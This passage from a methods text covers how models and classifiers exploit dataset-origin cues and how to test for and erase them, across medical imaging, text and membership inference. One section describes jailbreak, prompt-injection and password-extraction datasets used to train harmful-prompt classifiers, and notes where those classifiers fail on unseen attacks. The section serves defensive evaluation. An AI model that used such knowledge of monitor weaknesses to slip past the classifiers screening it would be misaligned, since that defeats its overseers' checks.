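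*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) combines a test of this kind with a medical task. The researchers prepared images from three datasets in exactly the same way and ran them through a frozen network pretrained on mammograms. A classifier trained on the network's embeddings told the datasets apart with an average AUC of 0.9998.

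Their main dataset came from a Canadian screening programme, in which most exams are normal. Training on it alone gave an AUC of 0.737 for finding suspicious exams. They then added only abnormal cases from the other two datasets, and kept the Canadian test set unchanged.

| Abnormal cases added to the training data | AUC on Canadian exams |
|---|---|
| None | 0.737 |
| Chinese digital mammograms | 0.644 |
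| Scanned film mammograms | 0.640 |
| Both | 0.620 |

Every added image was abnormal, so its source predicted its label perfectly. A classifier could fit these images by recognising the grain of scanned film, which would not help it with digital images from Canada. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the decline to features of this kind and to other differences between the datasets. The added abnormalities were also generally more obvious than those found in screening, so training on them could have made the classifier worse at finding subtle ones. Adding normal exams from the same outside sources would help distinguish these explanations, but neither source has any.

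### Medical centres in pathology embeddings

The colours of a tissue slide depend partly on the laboratory that stained it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compares the effects of laboratory and disease using 2,000 small images covering five cancer types from five medical centres. A linear probe on embeddings from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with an accuracy of 0.993 and the cancer type with 0.83.

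They also examined which images lie close together in each model's embedding. Their robustness index compares two counts over the $k$ nearest neighbours of every image:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

The numerator counts neighbours with the same cancer type $y$ as image $i$, and the denominator counts those from the same centre $c$. The researchers used 50 neighbours. If an average image has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2.

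A score of 1 is not ideal, however. An embedding that grouped images by cancer type and contained no trace of the centre would have an index of about 4, because about a quarter of an image's neighbours in this dataset would still come from the same centre by chance.

The most informative test examined which neighbours caused a nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes. This classifier gives each image the most common label among its neighbours. For the two cancer types with images from all five centres, about 20% of the misleading neighbours should come from the image's own centre by chance. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This links the classifier's mistakes to the centre. But a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the whole embedding, and a classifier trained to predict cancer type might give less weight to the parts that reveal the centre.

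The index has since become part of a benchmark called PathoROB, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes as covering 28 biological classes from 34 centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found that none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69.

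### Holding out whole disasters

An analyst can also look for shortcuts without a probe for origin, by comparing a model with classifiers that receive only part of the information. Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) did this in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, using satellite images taken before and after earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters. The task was to predict whether an image tile contained at least one damaged building. They used embeddings from four models and two datasets, xView2 (19 disasters) and BRIGHT (11 disasters).

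With a random split, the mean balanced accuracy was 0.807 for xView2 and 0.818 for BRIGHT. With whole disasters held out, it fell to 0.638 and 0.568. The next table shows how well different kinds of information worked for disasters absent from training.

| Information given to the classifier | xView2 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Images before and after the disaster | 0.638 | 0.568 |
| Image after the disaster only | 0.617 | 0.553 |
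| Image before the disaster only | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Before and after images from different places | 0.617 | 0.552 |
| Number of buildings only | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Hazard type, sensor, data source and pixel size | 0.498 | 0.500 |

The records in the last row behaved like identifiers. They gave balanced accuracies of 0.725 and 0.600 on random splits because they helped a model recognise disasters with many damaged tiles, but they were useless for new disasters.

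The number of buildings did help predict damage in new disasters, largely because the researchers labelled a tile as damaged if it contained any damaged building. If 5% of buildings are damaged at random, a tile with two buildings has a 10% chance of containing a damaged one, while a tile with 50 has a 92% chance. Counting buildings doesn't depend on recognising the disaster, but it can't be used to find which buildings have collapsed, as a rescue team would need. Images taken before the disaster can't show damage either, yet in BRIGHT they worked about as well alone as when paired with the later images. Those later images come from radar, and the researchers fed them to the models as if they were ordinary colour images, which may have made the damage harder to detect.

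For the fourth row, Shibli and colleagues kept the classifier trained on correct pairs but swapped images among test tiles with the same disaster and label. The small drop suggests that the classifiers made little use of changes at a particular place. They say the controls show what information was available, not what the image classifiers used.

They also tried to improve the embeddings using only the training disasters. Giving every combination of disaster and label equal weight changed almost nothing. Compressing the embeddings from at least 9,216 numbers to 256 raised balanced accuracy on new disasters to 0.654 for xView2 and 0.594 for BRIGHT. Training a small network to place tiles with the same label close together gave 0.664 and 0.588. These gains recover only a small part of the accuracy lost when whole disasters were held out. They may come from less overfitting in general, since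 the researchers didn't test whether the disaster was harder to identify from the new embeddings.

### Embeddings that reveal their origin and still transfer

If recognising the dataset made models fail on other datasets, the models from which the dataset is easiest to identify should transfer worst. Luu and Tuchinov tested this by training probes on 16 datasets to recognise four common types of MRI scan, then testing them on the seventeenth. The types differ in the scanner settings that make particular tissues bright. The table shows balanced accuracies for some of their networks. Chance is 0.06 for the dataset and 0.25 for the type of scan.

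| Network | Dataset | Scan type, within a dataset | Scan type, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Small untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 3DINO with random weights | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

3DINO was best both at identifying the dataset and at transferring between datasets. Luu and Tuchinov's explanation is that most networks represent the difference between scan types differently in each dataset. Suppose types A and B differ mainly in the first number of the embedding in one dataset, but in the second number in another. A probe can separate the two types perfectly within either dataset, but a rule learned from the first won't work in the second.

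To measure this, they calculated the direction from each dataset's centre to the average scan of each type, and compared the directions across datasets. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are at right angles, as in the example. The average cosine was between 0.11 and 0.21 for the simplest representations, 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D. Across all networks and unseen datasets, the average cosine had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on new data.

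Part of that correlation is inevitable because the calculation uses labels from the unseen dataset. But a version that used only the training datasets also ranked the networks reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.69. Agreement alone is not enough for good transfer. BrainIAC's directions agreed about as well as 3DINO's, but BrainIAC still transferred poorly because its scan types lay too close together compared with the variation within each type.

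The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that each dataset is shifted as a whole, by subtracting each dataset's average from its embeddings, which would correct such a shift. This did not significantly improve recognition of scan types for any network. It helped in one case when predicting a person's sex, raising balanced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61 for the 26 simple image measurements.

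Scan type is easier to predict than most diagnoses, so the pattern may differ for disease. For this task, though, an analyst who chose the network that revealed the dataset least would have picked 3DINO with random weights instead of the pretrained version, which worked best on new data.

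## Screening language data for dataset, author and date

Some texts in a collection are more closely related than others, for example because they come from the same website or dataset, have the same author or annotator, or date from the same month. Closeness in time is a matter of degree, so a text from March is closer to one from April than to one from ten years earlier. Websites and authors are usually either the same or different, so the analyst holds out all the texts from particular websites or authors. A word can reveal a text's origin and also carry information that the model needs.

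### Datasets of harmful prompts

Many chatbots and AI agents use a separate classifier to catch harmful prompts, and developers usually train it on a mixture of public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 such datasets. The harmful prompts include requests for dangerous information, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document that an agent reads). The harmless ones include everyday questions and old emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

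After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 17 remained. Six contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to label every prompt in those 11. In a dataset called Mosscap, every prompt follows the same opening message, which gives the model a secret password to protect. All the prompts are attempts to extract the password, so a classifier could label them correctly from the opening message alone.

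The screen is leave-one-group-out validation with datasets as the groups.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, random folds | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Datasets with only one label don't account for the whole drop. One dataset was half harmful and half harmless, so recognising it would not reveal the label, but accuracy on it still fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Some of the drop must come from attacks unlike any in the other datasets, which would be hard to detect even if the classifier ignored origin.

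To find the cues behind the drop, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature is supposed to respond to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and calculated how much of its weight each feature kept when a dataset was missing:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

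Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the data. Its weight drops to 0.1 when one particular dataset is removed, but stays between 0.7 and 0.9 when any other single dataset is removed. The feature's retention is then 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. For Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights met this definition. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked useful to someone who compared only those rates. Seven features had retention below 0.3 and 28 had retention below 0.7, so the count depends heavily on the cut-off.

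The screen mainly errs by flagging features that detect real attacks found in only one dataset. If Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks, a feature that detects requests for passwords will lose its weight when Mosscap is held out. Low retention shows that the evidence for a feature comes from one dataset, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the feature a shortcut. Retention is also the lowest of many ratios, so features with unstable weights are more likely to fail the screen. When Fomin set the 14 flagged features to zero, the AUC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.001 because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the 14 features caused the drop.

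Holding out each dataset in turn takes one training run per dataset. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) needs less compute because it trains on 18 datasets and reserves nine others for testing. However, the nine supply only 376 harmful prompts, so the result depends a good deal on which datasets are reserved.

### Annotators who write the questions

Some datasets come from a single project but contain many sources, because each paid annotator who wrote examples is a separate source. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three such datasets. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 people, CommonsenseQA has 11,096 everyday questions by 132 people, and MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs by 380 people. An annotator's habits can give away the answer, for example if they tend to make the correct option longer than the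 wrong ones.

The researchers used BERT, a standard language model at the time, for three tests. They first added the annotator's identity to each example, which raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was smaller than the first of these and could have been chance. They then trained the model to recognise the five most productive annotators of each dataset from the text alone. This worked well for CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, but poorly for MNLI, where all the scores were below 0.5. (F1 combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect score is 1.)

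Finally, they held out annotators from training. For OpenBookQA, these were five groups of five people who had each written few questions. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

Accuracy can fall on this test because the held-out annotator's questions are hard, even if the annotator's habits don't matter. To separate the two causes, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training data. If the questions were simply hard, a few extra examples should make little difference. Accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for the top annotators of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed for MNLI. The drops on MNLI therefore seem to come mostly from difficulty. For the other two datasets, the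 model needed examples from the same person, although it could have been learning that person's subject matter as well as their habits.

### Authors and their topics

An author-disjoint split puts all of a person's texts in either the training set or the test set. It suits authorship verification, in which a model decides whether the same person wrote two texts, because the model can do this for authors it has never seen. It can't test a model that chooses from a fixed list of authors, since the right answer would be missing from the list.

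Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, built a German benchmark of this kind from a fan-fiction website. They assigned 80% of the authors to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. This split stops a model from recognising individual authors, but not from using topic. Two stories by someone who writes only about Harry Potter will share character names, while stories by two different people often won't. A model can learn from the training authors that shared character names mean a shared author, and apply that rule to new authors.

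Kiefer and colleagues required the two texts in each same-author pair to come from different stories, reviews of different stories or different forum threads. This removes the most obvious overlap, but two stories by the same person may still be set in the same fictional world.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much a style classifier depends on topic by using English translations of the Bible. The task was to identify the translation, and the researchers controlled how many passages the translations had in common. Their overlap measure is

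$$\alpha=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $S$ is the translation and $C$ is the passage. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation, and $I(C;S)$ is the part of it that disappears once the passage is known. The measure is the nesting check from the mouse data, turned around so that 0 means complete nesting. If each of two translations supplies ten passages, four of which are the same, $\alpha$ is 0.4.

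The researchers trained a language model called RoBERTa at different levels of overlap. With two translations, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Accuracy, different passages for each translation | Accuracy, same passages for both |
|---|---|---|
| Different passages for each translation | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| Same passages for both | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier with the best score in the table learned almost nothing about style that it could use when the passages were the same. Training on shared passages lowered the highest score by about eight points but produced a classifier that worked in both tests. Liu and colleagues also tried to use the classifier's internal representation to match each passage to its counterpart in another translation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time after training without overlap and less than 10% after training with full overlap.

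Few authors write about exactly the same things, so this control is rarely available outside parallel translations. Studies of ordinary writing have to hold out topics or communities instead. In *GerAV* (2026), another German benchmark, F1 averaged 0.06 higher when training and test texts came from the same kind of source. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports lower performance on Reddit communities absent from training, even with an embedding designed to separate style from topic. The main error in such tests is treating topic as a shortcut when it is a legitimate clue. For example, someone looking for a user's other posts on the same forum may be right to consider what that user likes to discuss.

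Deleting names from a dataset does little to hide its authors from current models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no list of candidates and no web access. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Topic probably helped here too, because a review describes the paper under review, which narrows down the likely reviewers.

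### Adversarial validation for dates

Kiefer and colleagues also compared texts written at different times. F1 fell by up to 0.21 as the gap between the two texts grew from less than a year to almost ten years. An analyst whose model will handle future texts can hold out the most recent period. This shows how far the score drops but not which features cause the drop.

Adversarial validation looks for those features by training a classifier to tell old samples from new ones. Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, describe a version that removes features automatically:

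1. Combine the old and new samples, and label each one only as old or new.
2. Train a classifier to predict this label, and measure its AUC on samples left out of training.
3. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold, remove the features that contributed most and go back to step 2.
4. When the AUC falls below the threshold, train the real model on the features that remain.

Like an autocorrelation threshold, this procedure doesn't use the labels that the real model has to predict. Suppose a company wants to find urgent support emails, with emails from 2024 as training data and emails from 2026 as the new samples. The figures below are invented. Overall, 17% of the emails were urgent in 2024 and 38% in 2026.

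| Feature | Share of emails, 2024 | Share of emails, 2026 | AUC for telling the years apart | Urgent when present, 2024 | Urgent when present, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footer from an old web form | 90% | 5% | 0.93 | 12% | 38% |
| The word "outage" | 10% | 40% | 0.65 | 80% | 80% |
| The word "refund" | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 60% | 10% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the procedure removes the footer first, then "outage", and keeps only "refund", which is equally common in both years. It makes sense to remove the footer, which identifies the period and had no connection with urgency in 2026. But "outage" means the same in both years and is more common in 2026 only because there were more outages. "Refund" has changed its meaning, perhaps because the company now handles refunds automatically.

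A model that uses only the word "outage" would classify 86% of the 2026 emails correctly, if 10% of the emails without that word are urgent. Labelling every email non-urgent would be correct 62% of the time. The model that remains after screening learned in 2024 that "refund" signals urgency, and it would be correct only 46% of the time in 2026.

Adversarial validation therefore errs mainly by discarding real causes that have become more or less common, just as an autocorrelation threshold discards rainfall. It also misses features whose frequency is stable but whose relationship with the label has changed.

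The procedure has both improved and worsened predictions. Pan and colleagues applied it to Uber's system for choosing which users should get which promotions. The classifier could tell old data from new perfectly, and dropping 28 of the 309 features raised the average AUC on later data from 0.620 to 0.642. On a public competition dataset called RL, the procedure lowered the AUC from 0.641 to 0.524 when boosted trees separated old data from new, but the AUC was 0.644 when a random forest did. The procedure can therefore be harmless or very damaging depending on which classifier ranks the features, and finding out which requires some labels from the new period.

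With such labels, the analyst can check whether each feature that is significantly associated with a class keeps the same association in later data, as *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) does. In the email example, this check would pass "outage", which signals urgency in both years. It would flag "refund", whose association reverses, and the footer, whose association disappears.

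*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, uses a related test for all features together. It trains one classifier to predict the period from the features alone, and another to predict it from the features and the label. If the label improves the prediction, the relationship between features and label has changed. For the emails, an "urgent" label on a message about a refund would point to 2024, but the same label would not help date a message about an outage.

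Removing every feature that might change would make a model much less accurate on data from its training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) compared models on yearbook photographs, product reviews and scientific papers, and concluded that the features that most improve accuracy within that period are also the first to degrade.

### Dates in tests of what a model has read

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use it, for example, to check whether a model was trained on copyrighted books or test questions. To evaluate a method, they need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members). When the training data is secret, the easiest non-members to find are texts written after the model's training ended, so a method can tell members from non-members by their dates.

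*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how badly date differences between members (texts in the training data) and non-members can distort results. In a benchmark called WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are from 2023 or later. The best published method found 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A rule that ignored the language model and checked only whether the latest date mentioned in each text was before 2023 found 52.3% at the same error rate. A bag-of-words classifier, which considers only which words a text contains, found 94.7%.

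These blind rules are provenance-only baselines, and they beat the best published methods on all eight benchmarks examined. On one benchmark made from books, the bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.914, which fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. Some of its success therefore came from recognising authors or their characters, but the lower score was still far above chance.

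Choosing members and non-members from neighbouring months doesn't remove the problem. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month.

The blind rules show that dates could explain the published scores, but not that the methods relied on dates. Other experiments come closer to showing that they did. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that scores generally rose as the non-members' dates got later. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia's validation text, which stood in for the suspected training data, with pages from after 2023. The methods still separated the two sets, so they were detecting the period rather than membership.

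Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, repaired the design using OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. They worked as follows:

1. They drew non-members from the same sources as the training data, such as web pages, programs and maths problems.
2. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. (Tokens are words or parts of words.)
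3. They searched for an equally large set of members with similar word frequencies and total length, and with similar dates and quality scores where these were available.
4. They ran a bag-of-words classifier on the result to check that it could not tell members from non-members.

The blind classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 for all nine kinds of text. The best real method averaged 0.68, much lower than expected from earlier benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members with random ones, scores changed by up to 0.42. For web pages about maths, the mismatch raised one method's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31, so a confounded benchmark can also make a good method look bad.

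The repair can miss some differences, because a bag-of-words classifier cannot detect word order and an average AUC of 0.50 can hide a few texts that are easy to identify. Das and colleagues found such outliers in an image-caption benchmark that also used matched members and non-members. The repair also requires public training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) still uses an updated WikiMIA for OpenAI's closed models because there are few alternatives, though it acknowledges that this dataset probably has the same flaw.

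A date in a text doesn't necessarily affect a model's answer, even when the model cites it. Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a human or an AI had written various documents. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was too old to come from an AI. On texts that an AI had written or edited from human ideas, its accuracy was 35.4% when it made this argument, compared with 80.3% normally. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the text changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The model may have used the date mainly to justify a conclusion it had reached from other evidence.

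### Training order in a model's activations

A language model can also carry information about when it was trained on a text, a kind of date that appears nowhere in the text itself. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on one group after another. They then asked the model what each alias meant, a type of question absent from the training data, and averaged its activations for each group.

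The six averages lay along a nearly straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a plane. The horizontal axis was the average difference between the first and last groups. This choice helps put those two at opposite ends, but it doesn't determine the order of the groups between them. An axis based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in order.

A linear probe distinguished aliases from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including aliases that the probe had not seen. After the researchers trained the model on all six groups mixed together for another 30 passes through the data, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 50% for a model trained on the mixed groups from the start.

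Because the aliases were random, no screen of the text could have found this signal, which comes from the model's training history. It also differs from a calendar date, because a text from 1850 can appear in the last week of training. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end of the line.

The experiment shows that training order can be recovered from activations. After further fine-tuning, the model could identify which of two stages an alias came from with about 80% accuracy, so it can access this information. The experiment doesn't show that models use the information in ordinary operation, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that they do. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

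A probe, meaning a classifier trained on a model's activations, could learn to rely on training order if the label depended on the training stage. Suppose a researcher teaches a model a set of false facts in a final round of fine-tuning, then trains a probe to distinguish them from true facts the model learned earlier. The probe might detect recent learning instead of falsehood, and it would then fail on false beliefs from early in training. Teaching the model some new true facts in the same final round would show whether this had happened.

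### When nobody recorded the source

All these tests require knowing which samples belong together, but many text collections no longer include each text's author, website or date. An analyst can look for exact copies, shared templates, signatures and web links, and group similar texts with a clustering algorithm. The clusters can serve as held-out groups, but they may not correspond to sources.

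Suppose a company has 400 emails from two websites, with 100 about billing and 100 about deliveries from each. A clustering algorithm will probably group them by topic into two clusters of 200. Holding out the billing cluster leaves 100 emails from each website in the training data, so the model can still use any cue that identifies the websites. A drop in its score would show that billing emails differ from delivery emails. If the score didn't drop, the model might still fail on emails from a third website. Clusters of the photographs based on content likewise mixed collections that a probe could tell apart.

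Clustering can show that the recorded groups are too narrow. Fomin found that prompts from the same dataset were more alike on average than prompts from different datasets, but two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, were also close to each other. The classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin held out both. The second figure is more relevant to how the classifier would handle a new kind of attack.

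Language models can also suggest authors. On recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, but only a quarter of its answers met that threshold. It is much better at recognising people who have published a lot online, so the inferred groups would leave out most other writers. Naming anonymous authors also raises a privacy problem.

Dates are harder to reconstruct than topics. A text that mentions 2019 was probably written in 2019 or later, but the mention doesn't show which year. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore advises researchers who study change over time to consider time coverage first when choosing a dataset, because no method of splitting the data can supply missing dates.

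If the source is known for even a few hundred samples, the analyst can check how well the clusters match the known sources. A good match supports using the clusters for other samples collected in the same way. If no sources are known, the analyst should report the result as a score on held-out clusters, because the analyst cannot tell whether any source was absent from training.

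## Testing reliance on origin and removing it

A probe can show that an embedding contains information about where a sample came from, but a model trained on that embedding may not use it. To test whether it does, the analyst has to alter the suspected feature and see how the model's predictions change. If the model relies on the feature and fails on data from new sources, the analyst can try to remove the feature, which is difficult when other features carry the same information.

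### Swapping a feature between samples

In the earlier example of two hospitals, 90 of 100 patients at A are ill, compared with 10 of 100 at B. A model receives a hospital code along with measurements from each X-ray. To test whether the model relies on the code, an analyst picks an ill patient from each hospital, swaps their codes, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again without retraining it. If the score of the patient from A drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the model relies on the code.

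A test that swaps a suspected feature between two patients should use patients with the same label, because many such features carry information about more than origin. For example, swapping the borders of two X-rays might also transfer signs of disease if one patient were ill and the other healthy.

The analyst should compare individual predictions, since these can change while the overall score stays the same. If the model uses only the code, shuffling codes separately among the ill and the healthy leaves the AUC at 0.90, because 90 ill patients and 10 healthy ones still have A's code. The shuffle also changes the code for only 18% of patients, so deliberately exchanging codes between hospitals is a more sensitive test.

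If swapping the hospital code hardly changes the predictions, the model may be ignoring the code, or it may be identifying the hospital from something else, such as the brightness of the image. Swapping all the suspicious features together helps distinguish these cases. A large change can also mislead, because a patient with hospital B's code and hospital A's image brightness is unlike anyone in the training data, and flexible models can respond erratically to such combinations.

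When the cue is a visible part of an image, the analyst can delete it and compare the effect with that of deleting a random part of the same size. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) did this in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, using a network that looks for cancer in slides of stomach tissue, which it divides into thousands of small patches. Removing the patches to which the network gave the most weight lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.104 on average, compared with 0.0006 for the same number of random patches. The network therefore relies on those patches, though the test can't show whether it responds to cancer cells or to something else in them. Deleting a metal token from the corner of an X-ray would be a more specific test, because the token is unrelated to disease.

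### Erasing an attribute from an embedding

An embedding has no single column to swap, so the analyst erases the directions that reveal the attribute. *Amnesic Probing* is the name of both the test and the 2020 paper that introduced it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, describe the steps:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the embedding reveals the attribute. Erase the attribute, and confirm that a new probe fails.
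2. Measure how far the model's score on its main task falls.
3. Erase the same number of random directions instead, and compare the two falls.
4. Give the model the attribute's true values, and see whether the score recovers.

They used the test to find out whether the language model BERT relies on grammar when it predicts words. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure. The table shows the results of erasing each word's grammatical role, which has 41 categories, with three methods explained below.

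| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without grammatical roles | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP removed so much that removing random directions did even more damage, so its result is no evidence that BERT uses grammar. The other two methods removed far less and had a clearly larger effect than random removal.

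This comparison needs more than one random removal, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between random choices of directions that a single draw could, by chance, make a relevant feature look irrelevant. The analyst should also try to match the variance removed as well as the number of directions. If the embeddings vary far more along the source directions than along most others, removing the same number of random directions changes them less.

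| Result of erasing the source | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The score falls much more than after random removals | The model relied on the source, or on something erased along with it |
| The score falls about as much as after random removals | The test removed too much to be informative, or the source directions matter no more than others |
| The score hardly falls | The model did not need what was erased, though it may still use other traces of the source |
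| The score recovers when the model receives the true source | The missing source information explains the fall, unless the model is now using the source in a new way |

The last doubt applies to the BERT experiment, where restoring the true grammatical roles after mean projection brought accuracy to 96.8%, slightly above the original. The model may therefore have gained information it hadn't used before.

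### Removing a column or a shift

An analyst can remove a column from a table of predictors by deleting it and retraining the model. Suppose the model relies only on the hospital code and has an AUC of 0.90, but image brightness also identifies the hospital correctly for 95% of both ill and healthy patients. Replacing the code with a constant in the old model lowers the AUC to 0.50. A model retrained without the code can use brightness instead and reach 0.86, so deleting the column leaves nearly all of the shortcut in place.

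Centring removes a shift that affects a whole source. The analyst calculates the average embedding $\mu_s$ for each source $s$ and subtracts it from every sample $x_i$ from that source:

$$\tilde{x}_i=x_i-\mu_{s(i)}$$

Centring doesn't require labels, but the analyst must know each sample's source and have enough samples from a new source to estimate its average. If sources differ in the share of their patients who are ill, their averages also contain some of the disease signal, and centring removes that too.

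ComBat, which comes from genetics and is widely used on brain scans, adjusts both the average and the spread of each measurement. It first estimates the value $m$ expected from characteristics the analyst wants to preserve, such as age and diagnosis. It then estimates how far site $s$ shifts the measurement ($\gamma_s$) and how much it stretches the remaining variation ($\delta_s$), pooling information across measurements so that estimates for small sites are more stable. The corrected value is

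$$x^{*}=\frac{x-m-\gamma_s}{\delta_s}+m$$

Suppose a person's age predicts a cortical thickness of 2.5 mm, but the scanner adds 0.2 mm and doubles the remaining variation. A measurement of 2.9 mm is then corrected to (2.9 − 2.5 − 0.2)/2 + 2.5 = 2.6 mm. To preserve differences related to diagnosis, the correction must use each patient's diagnosis, so including the test patients' diagnoses leaks information about the answers into the test data. Rahbar also cites work showing that a linear classifier may still recognise the site after such a correction, because sites can differ in how measurements vary together.

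### Removing directions

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes whatever a linear classifier uses to recognise the source. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the source. With two sources, it learns a single direction $w$.
2. Remove each embedding's component along that direction:

$$x'=x-\frac{w^{\top}x}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

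3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Mean projection removes the direction between one group's average and the average of the rest, without training a classifier. In experiments on removing gender from word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding less.

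*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under the usual kinds of loss, exactly when every source has the same average embedding. Its method, closed-form linear erasure, produces equal averages with the smallest possible change to the embeddings:

1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and those variations are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
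2. Find the directions that correlate with the source. With $K$ sources there are at most $K-1$.
3. Remove the embeddings' components along those directions.
4. Undo the rescaling.

As a formula, with $\mu$ for the overall average, $W$ for the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ for the matrix that undoes it and $P$ for the projection onto the source directions,

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Unlike centring and ComBat, these methods don't need to know a new sample's source, because they apply the same transformation to every sample.

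### A projection in two dimensions

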